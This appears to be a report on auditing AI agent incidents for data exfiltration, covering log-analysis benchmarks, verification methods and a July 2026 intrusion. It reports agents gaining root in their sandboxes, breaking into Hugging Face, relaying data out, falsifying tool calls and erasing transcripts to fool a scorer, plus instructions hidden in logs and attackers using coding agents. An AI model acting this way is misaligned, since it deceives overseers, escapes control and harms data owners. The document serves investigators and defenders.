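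The reviewers tested some of the results. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the analysis agents estimated them from moments when an agent had seen a clock, for example by running a command that prints the date. To measure the error, the reviewers hid known times one by one and compared them with the estimates. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. But the worst estimate was about nine hours off, and known times tend to occur close together, where estimating is easiest. The reviewers therefore also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. The estimates that fell between known times were within a few minutes of the true times.

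Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. They also say that without the agents, the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. Both judgments seem fair, and they suggest using models to find evidence and people to decide what it means.

### A benchmark that includes exfiltration

A benchmark can measure how much a model misses because the events in the benchmark's logs are already known. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) presents AuditBench, which has 51 scenarios. The researchers staged 25 on their own machines and took the other 26 from a public collection of attack logs. The models had four tasks: deciding whether an alert was a real attack, finding ways an attacker had arranged to keep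 access, finding movement to other machines, and finding exfiltration.

The logs come from the computers' operating systems, not from the network. They record which program read a file and which program opened a connection, evidence that a request log lacks. In one scenario, five minutes of activity on a Windows computer produced 722,782 lines. The researchers condensed these to 3,917 by keeping one line for each action that a program took on a file, another program or a connection.

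For the exfiltration task, a model had to give the stolen file's name and location and the time it left. It read logs from seven thefts and 15 harmless scenarios. The five staged thefts used HTTPS, an attacker's control channel, cloud storage, DNS and a USB drive. The results below combine both sources of logs, in the condensed format:

| Model | Thefts found, out of 7 | False reports | Share of reports that were real |
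|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 | 4 | 56% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 5 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 18 | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 37 | 16% |

The models did best overall on exfiltration. The paper's false-positive rates for this task look tiny, at most 0.09%, because every log line counts as a chance to make an error. The share of reports that were real is more useful to an investigator. Checking ten reports from GPT-5 to find seven thefts is a good use of time, and checking 44 from Gemini 2.5 Pro is still far better than reading 76,000 log lines.

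Seven thefts are too few for a precise score. A model that found all seven could have a true detection rate as low as about 65%. The scenarios were also short, between 20 seconds and 36 minutes, because they assumed the investigator already knew from an alert which part of the log to read. All five models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Exfiltration scores also depended heavily on the size of the pieces the log was split into, although Anand and colleagues describe performance as fairly stable across sizes. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all five staged thefts with 400 lines per piece, but only two with 200, 800 or 1,600.

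The prompt made a large difference too. The first version asked the model to identify the thefts and give an explanation. The second described common methods of exfiltration, told the model to ignore system and temporary files, and asked it to give evidence for and against each suspicion before rating it low, medium or high. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini's F1 score rose from 0.12 to 0.62, mostly because it made fewer false reports. The researchers had refined the second prompt by looking at errors on some of the benchmark's scenarios, so the improvement on new logs might be smaller.

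The table counts only verdicts of high suspicion. If medium ones were included, Llama 4 Maverick would have found three more thefts but also made roughly 140 more false reports.

The models' false reports often relied on the names of files, programs or tasks. Across all four tasks, four or more models made the same false report in only 19 cases, and in 18 of these they relied heavily on such names. For example, two models treated a scheduled task called `clear_logs` as evidence of an attack, though the dataset's creators had labelled the activity harmless. None of the 19 cases came from the exfiltration task, so an investigator could save time by asking several models and starting with the thefts they agree on. The investigator should still check the other reports, because two of the five models missed some of the thefts.

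Another benchmark, ExCyTIn-Bench (2025), is closer to a long investigation. As Anand and colleagues describe it, a model has to query a database of logs from Microsoft's cloud and security services to answer detailed questions about an incident. This also tests whether the model can find the relevant logs, whereas AuditBench provides them.

### NetAgent and unfamiliar traffic

Language models do much worse on raw network traffic than on logs that describe events in words. *NetAgent* (Fu, Song and Gao, 2026) tested five models on a recording with 1,000 connections from a banking trojan that regularly contacted its controller. No model found more than three of the connections, and the models reported attacks that weren't in the recording.

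NetAgent uses ordinary software for the calculations. One agent decides what to investigate, a second plans the analysis, and a third writes and runs code using a library of 157 tools taken from published research. The planner also has a set of rules that turn knowledge about attacks into measurable features. For example, a rule for detecting secret cryptocurrency mining could be to look for connections that last over ten minutes, with small packets and long gaps between them.

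Fu and colleagues tested NetAgent on nine tasks, such as detecting web attacks and malicious domain names, but not on detecting exfiltration. NetAgent's F1 score on web attacks was 99.95%, and several older methods scored nearly as well. The researchers then added five times as much ordinary traffic from a Japanese internet backbone. NetAgent's score fell by 4.85 points, while the best older methods fell by about 75, to around 25%. At that score, even a method that caught every attack would raise about six false alarms for each real attack. High scores on a clean dataset are therefore a poor guide to how a method will perform on a company's own network.

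The researchers treated all the added traffic as harmless, but a real backbone probably carries some scans and attacks, so a few of the alerts they counted as false alarms may have been correct.

In another test, the older methods learned from one dataset and then tried to detect attacks in a different one. The best of them scored about 3%, compared with 90.04% for NetAgent. This comparison may favor NetAgent because its tools and rules come from more than 50 published papers. Some of those papers probably used the same well-known datasets, so the second dataset may not have been entirely new to NetAgent.

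NetAgent normally runs on GPT-5.5. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash in all three roles, its score on web attacks was almost the same, at 99.93%. This is encouraging for investigators who can't send their logs to an outside provider, because DeepSeek publishes models that others can run on their own computers. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, worked well for writing code, but using it to make the decisions lowered the score by 17.54 points.

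### Checking the model's work

The simplest check is to require the model to cite a log entry for every claim and have a program confirm that the entry exists. This catches invented events but not misread ones, such as the `clear_logs` task, which was in the log. A person therefore has to read the cited entries for every claim that will affect the findings, such as which file left or whether an upload succeeded.

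An investigator can estimate how much a model misses by planting known events in a copy of the log. Suppose the investigator adds 60 uploads and the model finds 51 of them, or 85%. If it also finds 170 real uploads, there were probably about 200 in total, so it missed about 30. With only 60 planted events, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 92%, which puts the total between about 185 and 230. The planted events have to resemble real ones in size, format and encoding, because a model that finds 60 obvious uploads may still miss a disguised one. The investigator should keep the list of planted events away from the model and remove the events before writing the timeline.

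People should also read a random sample of the pieces in which the model found nothing. If they read 300 and find no missed events, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such pieces contain one. In a log with 5,000 of these pieces, almost 50 could still contain a missed event. The sample has to be random because a model asked to recommend pieces for review will pick those it has already scored as interesting.

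Sending the logs to a hosted model puts another copy of any passwords and customer data they contain outside the company. Running the model locally avoids this. Otherwise, a program can replace each secret with a label before the logs leave the company. If it uses the same label every time a secret appears, the model can still recognize that two requests used the same password. The program can easily miss secrets in encoded or compressed text, so this is less safe than running the model locally.

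### Instructions hidden in the log

An agent under investigation may have written much of the text in its own log, including web addresses, file names and messages. This text may include instructions, which a model reading the log could follow. An attacker could also plant instructions, for example to make the model leave out certain entries. In the July incident, many of the messages were requests and assignments from one agent to another. Wijk and colleagues worried that reading such material might make an analysis agent more likely to side with the agents it was investigating, although they found no specific case of this.

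AuditBench doesn't test attacks designed to deceive the model, so its scores don't show how well models resist them. If a suspicious name can make harmless activity look like an attack, a harmless name might also hide a real attack. An investigator can test for this by replacing the names in a copy of the log with neutral labels and rerunning the analysis. If the verdict changes, it depended on the names, and a person should review the underlying activity.

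Telling the model to treat the log as evidence and ignore any instructions in it may help, but isn't reliable enough on its own. Limiting what the model can do is safer. It should work on a read-only copy, without internet access or credentials, and return only fixed fields that a program can check. Then an instruction in the log can't make the model send data out or change the evidence. The instruction could still make the model omit an event, so a separate program should search for known indicators, and the investigator should compare the two sets of results.

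## What outbound requests alone cannot settle

Even a complete log of outbound requests may not show what encrypted data contained, where a relay sent it, whether an upload to a permitted site was harmful, what the recipient did with the data, or what the agent did without sending anything. The log also seldom shows which model made the requests or why. Investigators of the July 2026 intrusion answered several of these questions with a second record.

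### Encrypted content

An agent that encrypts a file before uploading it hides the content even from a proxy that decrypts HTTPS. But encryption requires a key, which the agent may leave in a script, the sandbox's memory or the transcript. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted by Schneier, the company deciphered most but not all of the July agents' payloads.

To identify a file with near certainty, the auditor needs the decryption key and a copy of the upload, so that the decrypted copy's hash can be compared with the original file's. Few proxies keep copies of uploads, so the copy usually has to come from the destination. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* describes copies the company retrieved from the agents' public repositories, which included stolen files with largely intact contents. Without the key, the auditor can still set an upper bound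 on how much data left.

### Requests made by a relay

A sandbox's log traces a request only as far as the first machine it reaches. The same problem arose at Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI, a script on the compromised servers fetched new commands from a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds and uploaded the results there. A search for regular intervals might have found this traffic, but the servers' outbound requests couldn't show who read the results.

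An auditor can sometimes trace data through a relay by matching the size and timing of what goes in with what comes out. This works for a large file if the relay carries little other traffic and forwards everything immediately. It fails if many senders share the relay, or if the relay stores the data until someone collects it, as the dataset did.

The relay's own log, or the final destination's access log, would settle the matter. But if an outside party owns the relay, it may have kept no log, and there may be several relays in a row. OpenAI observed agents using the Modal customer's sandbox to forward requests through short-lived tunnels and return results through public text-sharing sites, and each of these services has its own owner. So when a sandbox's log contains requests to a machine that could forward them, the lack of a request to a particular site is weak evidence that no data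 reached that site.

### Uploads to permitted sites

In July, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public Hugging Face dataset. Researchers routinely upload rows to public datasets, so the request itself would have looked ordinary. The malicious runs that most methods missed in the ANT benchmark were hard to detect for a similar reason.

Commands can be ambiguous too. Huntress's *Codex Red* describes a developer who used Codex to build two applications and to deal with malicious activity on the same Linux computer. Codex hid some of the symptoms without fully removing the threat, and its commands made it harder for Huntress's analysts to work out what had happened.

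Even if a decrypted log names the account or project that received the file, the auditor still needs the destination's records of who owned the account and who could read the project. The auditor also needs evidence of what the operator had authorized.

A transcript isn't always reliable evidence of authorization. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an attacker who told his agents that everything was part of an authorized security test. OALABS notes that often the only difference between such a test and a ransomware attack is "who pays for the report". To check this kind of claim, an auditor needs the test contract or confirmation from the system's owner.

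### What the recipient did with the data

A successful upload shows that data arrived, but not what happened to it next. In July, one agent listed and read four result files that others had uploaded to a public dataset. OpenAI could reconstruct this because it had that agent's records. If a stranger had read the same files, the evidence would have been in Hugging Face's access log.

The most useful record for stolen credentials is the login history of the service that issued them, which can show whether anyone used a credential before its owner replaced it. For stolen documents, the destination's access log can show the first download, but no log can prove that nobody passed on a copy afterwards.

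OALABS's attacker asked Claude to estimate how much ransom his victims' data might bring, and Claude ranked the companies in a report titled "Goldmine". The session log is therefore good evidence that he wanted to make money from the data. To find out whether he succeeded, an investigator would need records of sales or payments.

### Steps that sent nothing

Steps that sent no data still matter to an auditor looking for exfiltration, because they determine which data the agent could send later and often reveal what it was trying to do. On July 9, for example, an agent gained root access to the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox. A second agent did the same that night and then tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. A log of outbound requests would normally show only the attempt to reach the internet.

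A sufficiently detailed transcript or process log can show the earlier steps. Origin tested the activity records that coding agents can export and found that Claude's included each tool's name, input and result size, but not the result itself. An auditor with only these records might learn that an agent opened a settings file and received 4,000 bytes, but would need a copy of the file to know whether it contained a password.

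Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you’ve got this* points to another source, the prompt logs that Claude Code, Codex and similar tools leave on the computers where they run. These logs can show what a person asked for.

### Model, number and motive in July

The four main accounts of the July intrusion differ on which model was responsible, how many agents took part and what the agents' goals were. Much of the disagreement arises because the accounts rely on different records.

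| Account | Main evidence | Model | Number | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 16 | Platform logs and recovered actions | Unknown | A "swarm" of sandboxes | Not stated |
| Hugging Face, later timeline | The same kinds of record, including answers submitted to the test | An OpenAI model | Described as one agent | Stealing test solutions |
| Wijk and colleagues | Messages, and transcripts with reasoning | About 95% research model, 5% GPT-5.6 Sol | About 700 agents | Learning how the scorer worked |
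| OpenAI | Test runs, training runs and infrastructure records | Mainly the research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Agents in multiple test runs | Finding solutions |

Hugging Face suspected from the start that the attacker was using a harness built for security research. But commands don't normally include the name of the model that wrote them, and behavior doesn't reliably identify the model either. For example, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent reproduced an exploit that the research model had already used against Hugging Face, so the two left similar traces. OpenAI, which ran both models, had the reliable record.

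Even with that record, the models' shares depend on what an auditor counts. A search for transcripts mentioning the main message board returned 1,074 from the research model and 122, or about 10% of the total, from GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol made up only about 5% of the agents in the attack, and they can't rule out a small contribution from other models.

Hugging Face could describe hundreds of agents as one because they shared a common base, tools and credentials. The reviewers' figure of about 700 comes from messages and transcripts and includes agents that may have taken part only briefly. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in.

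The dispute over motive is harder to resolve. Hugging Face had the agents' commands and test submissions, and it said it was inferring that the agents wanted to steal solutions. That is a reasonable explanation when an attacker breaks into a company and copies benchmark files.

Wijk and colleagues read the agents' written reasoning and reached a different conclusion. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret strings that ExploitGym accepts as proof of success. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a string obtained in the wrong way, a check that OpenAI hadn't actually implemented. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. They hoped Hugging Face had records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked.

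OpenAI instead writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Some of its own figures fit the reviewers' explanation better. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If those tasks were impossible, there was no valid solution to steal. But an unsolved task may still be possible, and on July 8 agents asked one another for public material related to the tests.

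For the agents on the board, the reviewers' account is more convincing because it explains why those agents kept going after they could generate the strings. The agents also made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, although they wanted to falsify their actions. But the reviewers relied on analysis agents that tended to accept the attackers' point of view, and hundreds of agents may not all have had the same aim. An investigator who assumed that the agents wanted only solutions might search for stolen benchmark files and overlook stolen records of earlier test runs.

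### Two other cases of attribution

OALABS had much better evidence of what the attacker it studied wanted. In June 2026, it published an analysis of files that a server's owner saved after discovering an intruder was using the machine as a base. The intruder had installed Claude Code and Codex there, and their logs contained his prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' reasoning from more than 1,000 sessions. Other files documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

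According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the attacker's prompts show that he often gave only vague instructions and that Claude researched the targets, wrote the attack code and collected the data. The victims' network logs couldn't have shown which decisions were his and which were Claude's. The article also reports that he asked Claude to edit his résumé, which contained his full name, and later confirmed his home IP address to the agent.

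The attacker had copied the Claude installation from a software developer's server, along with the developer's earlier sessions, so an auditor who relied on the installation's history alone might have blamed the developer. OALABS had to put the sessions in chronological order to separate website work from attacks. A search for refusals wouldn't have helped much, because the logs contained only ten policy violations, nine from Claude and one from Codex.

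In *AI agent at the wheel*, Clark (2026) had less evidence for his analysis of an intrusion that the security company Sysdig recorded on May 10, 2026. Sysdig had the attacker's commands but no prompts or model records, so Clark inferred from four signs that an AI agent was choosing the commands as it went.

| Sign | Why Clark attributes it to an agent | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
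| Requests for particular tables in an unfamiliar database | An agent guessed what the database contained | The attacker had queried the list of tables eight seconds earlier and could have chosen from it |
| A comment in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do" | It looks like a planning note, and the commands came quickly from six addresses | A person or a chatbot wrote the comment, and a relay changed the address |
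| Output divided into short, labelled-off pieces | This format suits a model with limited room for text | A programmer wrote the commands for another program to read |
| Passwords and names reused from earlier output | An agent read each result before choosing the next step | A script extracted the values, or a person copied them |

Clark acknowledges that a good script could produce some of these signs, but argues that all of them together point to an agent. His argument from speed is weaker than it looks. He calls the pace "sub-second" but also writes that the attacker sent one block of commands every ten seconds, and a person could paste commands from a chatbot at that rate. A language model therefore probably wrote the commands, but it is less clear whether an agent ran them without a person, which the attacker's session log would settle.

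A log of connections would have shown only a few short encrypted sessions and none of the four signs. The number of addresses is also a poor guide to the number of attackers. In July, many agents shared one base, while Clark's attacker spread 12 cloud requests over 11 addresses in 22 seconds.

Attribution also needs evidence that outsiders can check. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a China-linked group had used Claude Code for espionage. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) notes that independent researchers disputed the report because it contained no indicators. Anthropic may have had good evidence in its account records, but its report gave other investigators nothing to search for in their own logs.

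### Falsified transcripts

A transcript can answer many questions that a request log can't, but the agent may be able to falsify it. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls, where the transcript showed one command while a different one ran, in about 7% of the July transcripts. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases the reviewers saw, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

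All the falsified calls that the reviewers found were small, obvious tests. The reviewers looked for subtler or more extensive tampering and found none, but they can't rule it out because better falsification would be harder to detect. They doubt it happened mainly because they would have expected to see attempts of intermediate size as well.

OpenAI also found attempts to tamper with records, but says that none it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' finding that agents had altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave the reviewers. OpenAI's graders and monitors may read a different record, or OpenAI may mean that no agent changed an entry after it was written. The reviewers also found no successful change of that kind, but an entry can be false when it is first written.

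These cases are a strong argument for a request log that the agent can't reach. If a transcript shows a harmless command while the agent uploads a file, a proxy outside the sandbox can still record the upload, and the auditor would find a request with no matching command. The auditor can also check whether the transcript reports a download that the proxy never handled. Comparing the two records can't expose a falsified step if neither the real action nor the reported one involves a network request.

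Storing the log on another machine doesn't protect it if the agent can take over that machine too. OpenAI's copy of the July message board came from the package mirror and dates from July 20. By July 19, agents had administrator rights on the cluster that ran the mirror, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues think it's unlikely that they did, but can't rule it out. The reviewers could have checked for changes if there had been a copy of the mirror's log on a separate server.

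### What a missing record proves

The strength of the evidence from a search that finds no leak depends on how likely the log and the search were to reveal one. If 100 of 1,000 similar incidents are leaks, the probability of a leak before the search is 10%. With a log that would show 90% of leaks, the search finds 90 and comes up empty in the other 910 incidents, of which 10, or about 1%, are leaks. If the log would show only half the leaks, the search finds nothing in 950 incidents, and 50 of those, or about 5%, are leaks.

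In general,

P(leak | nothing found) = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

where p is the probability of a leak before the search and c is the probability that the search would find a leak if there was one. The formula assumes that the auditor has checked every hit and discarded the false ones.

| Chance of finding a leak (c) | Probability of a leak after finding nothing, starting from 10% |
|---|---|
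| 99% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 9.99% |

The sampling rate in the last row is close to one used in practice. Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* cites Dapper, a Google system that recorded one in 1,024 of the operations it could trace. That was enough to find recurring performance problems, but searching such records for a single leak would be almost worthless.

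c depends on both the log and the search. If the log contains 95% of leaks and the search finds 90% of those, c is about 86%. An auditor also can't assume that a log with 95% of all requests contains 95% of leaks, because the missing requests may come from the machine the agent attacked. A second log helps most if it has different weaknesses. If both logs stop at the same relay, neither will record the request the relay sends onward.

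The starting probability matters just as much. If an alert or a suspicious transcript had raised the probability of a leak to 50%, an empty search with c at 90% would reduce it only to about 9%. Two auditors can therefore draw different conclusions from the same empty search, so each should state the starting probability they used.

A gap in the log can be evidence of a leak. Suppose an hour of entries is missing in 20% of incidents with a leak, because the agent sometimes deletes them, but in only 2% of incidents without one. If the probability of a leak was 10% beforehand, finding such a gap would raise it to about 53%. If a known storage failure caused the gap, it would not be evidence either way, and the auditor would have less of the log to examine.

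Some events would leave almost no evidence. Several July agents tried to erase recent parts of their transcripts, and a successful attempt could have erased its own traces, so searching the transcripts couldn't show much about whether any had succeeded. Wijk and colleagues relied instead on the agents' messages, which described repeated failures, and were relatively confident that no attempt had succeeded by July 13.

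### Four grades of finding

Incident reports use a few standard phrases to express how sure the investigators are. An auditor should give each phrase a fixed meaning and name the records that support its use.

| Grade | What it should mean | Example from a report |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A reliable record shows the event, and the auditor has checked it | OpenAI "confirmed the publication of the attacker-controlled image content" |
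| Consistent with | The evidence fits this explanation, but also fits others | Clark calls a time gap "consistent with" an attacker moving credentials between tools |
| No evidence of | The auditor searched named records and found nothing | Hugging Face found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces |
| Ruled out | The event would have left a trace in a record that is complete and reliable, and there is none, or the event was impossible | Wijk and colleagues "cannot rule out" that agents edited their transcripts |

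"Consistent with" is easy to misuse, because almost any evidence is consistent with several explanations. Clark describes a "four-minute gap" between the theft of the credentials and their first use, but his own timeline puts the gap at about an hour, and the explanation would fit an hour equally well. Whenever a report uses this phrase, it should mention at least one competing explanation.

A finding may need separate grades for what an agent did and for what happened as a result. OpenAI confirmed that an agent had replaced a trusted container image (a packaged program and its files) in the mirror's cache with its own version, but found no evidence that another workload had downloaded or run the replacement. To rule that out, OpenAI would need a complete record of downloads from the mirror for as long as the replacement was there. The mirror's own log would be weak evidence, since agents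 had administrator access to the mirror. Records from the machines that could have run the image would be better.

In its first report, Hugging Face distinguished between levels of certainty. It had found no evidence of tampering, described its software supply chain as "verified clean", and was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer data. Dubach considers this the right level of certainty for a first notice.

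The later timeline goes further, calling five datasets "the only customer content accessed". The recovered logs have gaps and some payloads stayed encrypted, so Hugging Face can confirm access to the five datasets but can't rule out access to others. Complete access logs for every private dataset could support "only". Without them, it would be safer to write that the company had confirmed access to five datasets and found no evidence of access to others.
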